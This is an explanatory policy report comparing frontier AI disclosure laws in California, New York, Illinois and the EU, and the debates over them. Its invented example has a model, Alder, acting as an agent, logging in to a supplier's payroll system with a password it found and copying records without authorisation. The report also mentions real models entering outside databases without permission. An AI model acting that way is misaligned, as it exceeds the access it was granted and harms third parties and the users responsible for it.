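# Evaluation Reports, Incident Reports and Statements of Capabilities and Limits as Minimum Disclosure Duties for Frontier AI Developers

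## The three disclosures and the laws that ask for them

Frontier AI disclosure rules require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to report on those models to the public, a government body, or both. The law usually identifies such a *frontier model* by the computing power used to train it, and the company that trains it is a *frontier developer*. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a statute since September 2025, and the European Union has applied comparable duties under its AI Act since August 2025. Developers must report how they tested a model and what the tests found, what the model can and cannot do, and what has gone wrong with it.

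An invented example helps distinguish these disclosures. Suppose a large developer releases a model named Alder in March 2027 and publishes a document of about eighty pages the same day. Much of the document describes tests. Staff gave Alder fifty exercises in breaking into computer networks, of which it completed thirty-one, and an outside firm repeated some of the runs. A shorter part describes the product, which works in thirty languages and produces text and images. The developer intends it for programming and office work, forbids customers to let it run industrial machinery unsupervised, and warns that the model loses track of what it is doing in tasks lasting many hours.

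Seven weeks later, a customer is using Alder as an agent, meaning that the model acts through software tools as well as answering questions. While reconciling invoices, Alder finds a supplier's password in a shared folder, logs in to the supplier's payroll system and copies the records. Nobody is hurt, but Alder had no authorisation to do this. The customer tells the developer, whose engineers trace Alder's steps. The developer then reports to a public authority what happened and what the developer has changed since.

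### What each disclosure contains and who receives it

An *evaluation report* describes the results of evaluations, which are scored tests, run under stated conditions, of what a model can do or tends to do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer must do so by the time it releases the model, and again when it releases a substantially modified version. The summaries go on its website in a "transparency report", the statute's name for what developers call a model card or system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

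The European report is longer and goes mainly to a regulator. Most of the detail is in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act, whose safety chapter is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks and explain the scoring and the *elicitation*: the prompts, tools, attempts and computing time that the testers used to draw out the model's best performance. Each relevant evaluation must come with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The company must submit the report by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can accept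 a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and has compared the four sets of rules, a signatory must publish only a summary, and only if and insofar as assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires one. Alder would therefore have to publish a summary online under California's law and give the AI Office sample transcripts under the Code.

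Some testing stays out of public view in the United States as well. In California, New York and Illinois, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, the developer's own use of a model before or without a public release. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

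The shorter part of Alder's launch document is a *statement of capabilities and limits*. The state laws require only a basic version of it. On or before release, the developer must publish the release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with its web address and a way to contact it. That list does not require the developer to warn that Alder loses track of what it is doing in long tasks. European rules come closer to a full statement of capabilities and limits, but it goes mainly to other businesses. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers document each model and pass the relevant parts to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. Those companies can request any further information they need for "a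 good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and developers must normally answer within 14 days. The AI Office can also request the documentation, but the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

An *incident report* is due after an event, rather than at a release date like the other two disclosures. Developers must send it to a public authority within 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the rule and the harm. The recipient in California is the Office of Emergency Services, in New York a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, in Illinois the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and in Europe the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The three states keep individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York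 and 2029 in Illinois. Whether the payroll break-in must be reported depends on the place, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, whereas most of the state categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

### A baseline, and the stronger rules it replaced

Rules of this sort set a *baseline*, the minimum that every developer in scope owes, whatever its record and however harmless its model looks. Heavier forms of regulation include licensing, which requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model; liability rules, which settle who pays when somebody is harmed; and limits on development, which cap what a company may train or forbid it to release a model that is too dangerous. None of the four rules requires Alder to wait for an official to approve its test results before it releases its model.

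Legislators in both California and New York considered a limit of that last kind. The first version of New York's statute prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum explained in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. SB 1047, the Californian bill that preceded SB 53, originally contained the same prohibition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 does not include the ban, and New York's legislators removed it when they rewrote their act, but both laws still require disclosure.

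The line between a baseline and a licence is less clear than the definitions suggest. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the administrative costs. Illinois has copied these requirements. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons and has no bearing on whether the model is safe, so the arrangement is closer to company registration than to a permit. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

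All four laws also impose duties beyond disclosure. In the three states, a large developer must write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, its policy for assessing severe risks and responding to each level of risk. It can be fined for breaking that policy. The AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks and secure the models against theft.

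The state laws require every frontier developer to provide only two of the three disclosures, the descriptive items and the incident reports. They also prohibit every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only *large* frontier developers must provide summaries of risk assessments. The fines for missing documents and unreported incidents also apply only to large developers, so a small company that fails to report an incident breaks the law in all three states but is not liable for those fines.

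### Which developers and which risks

California law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

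New York and Illinois now use the same two figures, though New York's first text did not. It counted a model only if the computing for its training had cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the amendment removed that condition. The amendment also removed a provision covering some smaller models produced by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York's law still differs in exempting universities doing academic research and in covering only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such geographical clause, so it may reach developers with no base in California.

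The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model carries *systemic risk*, which brings the strictest duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. METR notes that the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that the threshold might soon no longer single out the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. The documentation duties start much lower, because the Commission counts a model as general-purpose from 10^23 operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text (*Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

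Under these thresholds, a start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in all three states but does not have to provide a summary of its risk assessments in any of them. The state laws do not cover a company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, but the European presumption applies if it sells that model in the EU. The thresholds may change, because from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

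What the state laws require developers to assess is *catastrophic risk*, and the definition is narrow. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, through a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of the following:

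- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, lawful activities of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property. New York and Illinois adopted the definition almost word for word.

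Because the definition requires a "single incident", it would not cover a billion dollars in losses if a model helped a thousand separate swindlers steal a million dollars each. It also leaves out discrimination in hiring and the gradual effect of a chatbot on its users' mental health. The European list is wider in one respect. Signatories to the Code must assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and also harmful manipulation, with no fixed threshold of deaths or dollars.

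### From voluntary documents to enforceable duties

Developers published reports of this kind before they had any duty to do so. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the *model card*, a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses and test results. Developers adopted the format and expanded it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

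Two documents in the summer of 2025 prepared the way for legislation. In June a working group convened by Governor Newsom published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which recommended greater transparency and a system for reporting incidents. The legislature later cited it in the findings of SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice followed on July 10. The Code is voluntary, as the Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the underlying AI Act is binding. Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories are presumed to conform to the Act, though the Code's text states that adherence is not conclusive evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined,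 so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. A separate proposal to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems caused some confusion, but it does not directly affect these powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

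Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents can also sue under the act's whistleblower protections, for instance if a developer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, before California had finished SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 19. She signed on condition that the legislature bring it closer to the Californian model, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amending bill replaced the original article with a new one, much of it copied from SB 53. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) says Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, but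 it is the only account that gives a date, and it comes from a machine-written news site. The start date of January 1, 2027 is more certain because it is in the text of the amendment. Analyses from 2025 that compare SB 53 with RAISE mostly describe the version that the amendment replaced.

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The law also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not. As in New York, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

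The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year later, and lawyers disagree about when the model reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the 2028 date for the framework and the audit but no separate date for the reports, so on its plain wording they are due from 2027. However, a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under its framework, which Illinois will not require until 2028. This may matter little in practice, since the same companies already need a framework in California.

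At the start of December 2026, SB 53 and the European rules are in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are weeks from taking effect.

In the table below, "partly" under evaluation reports means the law requires only a summary of risk assessments. Under capabilities and limits, it means the developer must state uses and restrictions but need not describe what the model does badly. The European entries include disclosure to the AI Office or to downstream companies, even if the public sees nothing.

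| Rule | Developers covered | Evaluation report | Incident report | Statement of capabilities and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| California, SB 53 | Other frontier developers | No | Yes | Partly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Other frontier developers | No | Yes | Partly |
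| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Other frontier developers | No | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

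## Three views of what developers should have to disclose

Lawmakers, researchers and advocacy groups disagree about whether these rules require too much or too little of developers, and about which government should set them. For an invented model such as Alder, some would have the developer publish test results and report what goes wrong, so that officials learn how such models behave before writing stricter rules. Others think this leaves too much to the developer. They want outsiders to check the results and the law to require the developer to fix any serious danger the tests reveal. Still others would require less of the developer, rely on its voluntary cooperation, or have Congress write one set of duties for the whole country.

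### Disclosure as the right starting duty

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for starting with disclosure. A working group wrote it after Governor Newsom asked for advice on governing AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The group endorsed no particular bill, but looked for principles that lawmakers could use while experts still disagreed about how dangerous the technology was.

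The working group begins with an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety by 96 experts. A government that acts early may impose measures that prove useless. If it waits for proof, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave it no time to prepare. The evidence is already firm for some harms, such as scams, biased outputs and fake intimate images, but incomplete for catastrophic ones. When the group wrote, some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

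Disclosure lets a government act before that argument is settled. Legislators can require a developer to publish its own test results without knowing how dangerous its model is, then use those results to help decide whether to do more. Bommasani and colleagues call such measures evidence-generating policy. They would often share the information with the public as well as officials, because journalists, academics and civil society groups tend to notice technological harms first.

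Much of the support for disclosure duties comes from history. By the 1950s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own studies found the same. The companies still paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled, and the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single mild warning line on each packet. Oil companies behaved similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

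Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also chose these two cases, which mostly show the harm secrecy does and cannot show how often mandatory disclosure works. In both, companies knew about a danger and misled the public about it, which is as good a reason to check companies' statements as to require them. The working group accepts this and calls transparency "necessary but insufficient". Its slogan is "trust but verify", meaning that developers describe their systems, which they understand best, while outside evaluators and whistleblowers give everyone else a way to test the claims.

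The same reasoning applies to incident reports. Testing before release will not find every problem, and reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to list in advance. The working group would require reports from developers and accept voluntary ones from users. It recommends starting with a narrowly defined set of harms, which officials could widen later, because some systems in other fields have collected so many trivial reports that officials missed the important ones. The group also warns that some mandatory systems, such as those for vaccine reactions, appear to have low compliance.

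Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a blueprint for measures of this kind. A year later both men worked on *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a longer report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. The report argues that some dangers that were once hypothetical have since been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The evidence dilemma remains, because AI still changes faster than governments can study it.

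They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while empowering public bodies to verify what the companies say. They call the law "a critical first step" and think California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Two of the writers have since taken jobs connected to the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 working group, is now at Anthropic, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives incident reports.

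John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), he calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops faster than lawmakers can revise detailed rules. A statute might, for example, require every model to attempt the fifty network break-ins that Alder's developer used. Once models could complete all fifty, the test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one, and the legislature would have to amend the law. A duty to publish whatever tests the developer ran does not go out of date in this way. But it lets the company under scrutiny choose the tests, which is the critics' first objection.

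### Disclosure alone as too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman. In a November 2025 paper, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the group called the California law "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". It quoted Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

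The group's main complaint is that SB 53 may not require a developer to reduce a danger it has found. Suppose tests had shown that Alder could give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law would require the developer to summarise that result and follow its own safety framework, but it would not require the developer to reduce the risk if the developer had promised little in that framework. The group argues that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about such risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that had promised more could drop the promise by publishing a new version of its policy.

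SB 53 also provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so the group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law gives officials no emergency powers if a catastrophe looks imminent. The group's remaining objection applies mainly to a federal copy of the law, because Congress may take years to amend a statute that everyone agrees is out of date, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct its own definitions. A federal law should therefore let an agency set standards and adjust which models and incidents it covers.

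The group cited the RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models as an example of an enforceable standard, but New York's legislators later removed the ban.

The text of SB 53 supports the critics on verification, though. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as empowering public bodies to verify companies' claims, but it provides for no audit and no official testing of models. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but only if someone first discovers that it is false. Illinois's yearly independent audit partly answers the objection.

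*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, examines the theory behind disclosure laws, which is that published information disciplines companies with little further action by the state. In this theory, investors withdraw their money from reckless firms, customers go elsewhere, and managers take care because they fear embarrassment. The author doubts that this will restrain some of the most powerful companies in the world, arguing that SB 53 requires them to describe what they do but not to prove that it works. The law does not define "adequate" risk assessment or prescribe any tests, and a developer may release a model that has failed the tests it chose.

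The author finds little encouragement in other fields. Financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008, environmental impact statements have not halted ecological decline, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that problems persisted despite disclosure, but not how bad they would have been without it. The Californian working group also never expected disclosure to be enough by itself.

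The doubt about market pressure is harder to answer. Most of the people whom a major cyberattack or an engineered disease would harm are not choosing between AI developers, whereas a shopper who dislikes what is on a nutrition label can buy a different cereal. Bommasani and colleagues concede something similar when they observe that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society. They also admit that the effects of transparency are diffuse and often hard to measure.

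The author also questions whether the penalties will deter anyone, since $1 million is a small sum for these companies. People injured by a model cannot sue under the act, and the attorney general has hundreds of other priorities. The author suspects that California chose disclosure partly because it imposes costs on developers without threatening their business.

A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, scores SB 53 on ten principles using a four-level scale. The law never reaches the top level. It gets "partial" for security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" for five others including safety and accountability, and "absent" for data stewardship and explainability. But the principles come from a framework of 37, and the analysis acknowledges that no law will address them all. The scores measure how far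 SB 53 falls short of a complete regulatory code, a shortfall most supporters of disclosure would not dispute. The analysis concludes that the law secures only "disclosure of intentions".

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills from December 2026 that show what the critics would put in its place. One of them, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, would require developers to assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally. The state would assign the evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

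Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would make developers file independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The state could limit the computing power used for frontier research and require a minimum share for reducing risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills. Some in the industry also want more than disclosure. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027.

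### Fewer duties, or one set for the whole country

Many people who want lighter or more uniform rules object mainly to the number of governments making them. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation."

Thierer argues that the popular idea of states as policy laboratories fails when one or two large states effectively set the rules for everyone. A company that sells nationally has to satisfy the strictest state, so the others never get to test their own policies. He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. These figures cover AI policy in general, but the three frontier disclosure laws share much of their text.

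In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares a patchwork of state laws to the tolls on Rhine shipping in medieval Germany, calling it "the 50-state tollbooth problem". A single toll might be bearable, but a boat that has to stop at fifty may not be worth sending. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, responds to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for a federal framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*. He argues that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it is "a unifying, preemptive statute", meaning one that displaces state law. He thinks experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

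Uniform rules can still be strong. Maldonado (2026), in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, supports transparency requirements and independent audits along with a federal standard that prevents conflicting mandates. OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states. Developers would have roughly the same duties as they do now, but states could no longer add to them.

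Others question whether regulation should fall so heavily on frontier developers. Koonin, in a Hoover working paper, describes the demand for oversight and mandatory testing as a "predictable institutional response" to the arrival of powerful language models. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it at the frontier, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to manage the risk alone.

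Alder's break-in illustrates Howell's point. A rule about how companies store passwords might have prevented it, regardless of what the developer had published about its model. But her argument is compatible with disclosure, since a customer deciding what to let Alder access would welcome a frank account of its limits.

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 the president signed an executive order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Through voluntary reviews, officials can learn a good deal about models whose developers cooperate, but a developer with something to hide can decline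 to take part.

Opponents of mandatory disclosure also raise trade secrets, free speech and cost. The Californian working group anticipated all three:

- **Trade secrets.** A rival might learn something valuable from a published report. Bommasani and colleagues answer that developers lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and that they can give more sensitive material to the government alone, provided it keeps the material secure.
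- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not undue. A model's release date meets that description easily. A company's judgement of how likely its product is to help kill fifty people is a harder case.
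- **Cost.** Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it should cost them comparatively little. The working group adds that governments can keep costs down by avoiding duplicate reports.

These answers rest on a general claim that the industry's practices are still so immature that it can become more transparent with little or no loss of secrecy or innovation. The group says it "strongly" believes this but offers no measurement. The claim will weaken as practices mature and developers make the easy improvements.

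### The Great American AI Act

The most detailed federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, combines demands from all sides. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to get comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In an accompanying article, they argued that the most advanced systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", so protection should not depend on a person's zip code.

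DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's disclosure provisions, which borrow heavily from the state laws. Large developers would publish a safety framework. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Large developers would also have to hire private auditors licensed by CAISI, who would examine each company twice a year and whenever CAISI's director asked. The auditors would check compliance with the law and also judge whether the company's framework and precautions were adequate, a judgment SB 53 does not require from anyone. They would have to refer any violation involving imminent catastrophic risk to the federal or state attorneys general. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

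In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the restriction. It defines development as what a developer does or directs before deployment. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply their general laws to it. A document from Trahan's office says the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though Roll Call points out that the bill itself does not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce the federal standards.

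The wording is hard to apply to incident reports. A developer tests Alder before deployment, so a state rule about those tests looks like a rule about development. But the payroll break-in happened seven weeks after release. Read literally, the draft might leave a state free to demand a report of it, which is not what "federalized" suggests. The federal duties on disclosure and audits would themselves expire after three years. If Congress renewed the preemption but let the duties lapse, developers would have neither state nor federal rules on these subjects.

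The audits would provide much of the verification that Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked for seven months earlier, but the group opposed the draft because of the preemption. Carson called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the present floor under state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the focus on catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic body, said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". It announced its opposition within hours of the release.

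The history of tobacco regulation gives the opponents some support. Bommasani and colleagues recount how weaker federal rules preempted states that were trying to respond more firmly to the harm from smoking. They still want states to leave room for federal action that gives consumers comparable protection. The dispute over the draft is largely about whether three years of federal audits would be comparable to what the states might otherwise enact. California's new bills make that harder to judge, because the draft could conflict with some of their requirements for testing and controlling development.

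Nobody had formally introduced the full draft by December 2026, but its frontier provisions have moved a little further. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for model cards, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, and its sponsors present it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

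### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a society should accept for faster progress, but much of it depends on six questions of fact.

A legal duty to disclose adds little if developers voluntarily publish thorough reports and keep doing so when the results embarrass them. If they publish late or leave out the embarrassing parts, the argument for relying on voluntary disclosure fails.

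The case for disclosure as a source of evidence depends on whether the reports can be compared. If two developers give their models different tools and different amounts of time, officials who read both reports cannot tell whether one model is more dangerous or the tests were just different.

The Californian working group advised starting with narrow thresholds for reporting incidents, but the categories in the state laws would probably not cover Alder's break-in. Requiring developers to report every malfunction may overwhelm the office that reads the reports, but if they report only catastrophes, regulators will learn about them too late to prevent the first one.

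Critics who want audits assume that developers' own reports are sometimes unreliable, either because companies mislead the public or because they misjudge their own models in good faith. If outside checks rarely find anything the developer missed or concealed, audits may not be worth their cost.

Disclosure requires staff time and legal fees, and reports can give away information to competitors or attackers. Supporters expect these burdens to be small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while opponents expect them to grow with each new rule.

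McLaughlin's objection to multiple "tollbooths" holds only if developers must satisfy each authority separately. If California, New York, Illinois and the European Union would all accept much the same report, developers could get most of the benefit of a single rule without Congress preempting state laws. If they require different facts, forms and deadlines, the case for one national standard is much stronger, although developers would still have to write a separate report for the European Union.

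## Whether developers disclose enough without a legal duty

The best-known AI developers publish a good deal about their models even where no law requires it. But they publish more about what a model can do than about its risks, and several published less in 2025 than a year earlier. The longest-running evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT ("foundation model" means a general-purpose AI model). They released the third edition on December 9, 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). SB 53 took effect three weeks later, so the index covers what developers disclosed before any of the state laws applied.

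### Three years of scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. One indicator, for example, is whether the developer tests for risks before release and publishes the results at the same time as the model. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough to meet the written criterion.

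The team asked 23 companies to submit a report on their flagship model, and seven did. It compiled reports on six others from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two researchers separately scored each indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last at 14. The table shows seven of the better-known developers. A dash means the team did not score the company that year.

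| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

The 17-point fall in the average overstates the decline because four companies were new to the index in 2025, and their scores averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from roughly 55 to 49. Within that group, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, made large gains, while the other seven companies' scores fell.

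The researchers also changed the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some of the revised indicators were stricter. A developer could once earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

Disclosure also depends on whether companies cooperate with researchers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as in 2023, but this time companies were asked to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. On average, companies released new information on more than 16 indicators, which accounts for much of that year's rise in scores. In 2025 only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation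 Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Reports that the researchers compiled themselves scored about half as much as those from companies, partly because outsiders cannot find information that a company has never published.

Some of the decline is real, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta lost points in all three parts of the index. Its technical report for Llama 2 set out the kinds of behaviour it restricted, but it released no technical report for Llama 4 and made no similar disclosure elsewhere. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret, because its 2024 entry was a model anyone could download and its 2025 entry was not. Wan and colleagues describe changes like these on the nine indicators that stayed the same in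 both years but do not calculate a total for them, so the size of the decline remains uncertain.

The index measures whether companies publish information, not whether the information is accurate, so a company would get the same point for a false figure as for a true one, whether the error was honest or deliberate. Its designers are also not neutral about disclosure. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the project, helped write both the EU's Code of Practice and the California report that recommended transparency rules.

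Wan and colleagues published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but its scores are from 2025. There appears to be no 2026 edition yet.

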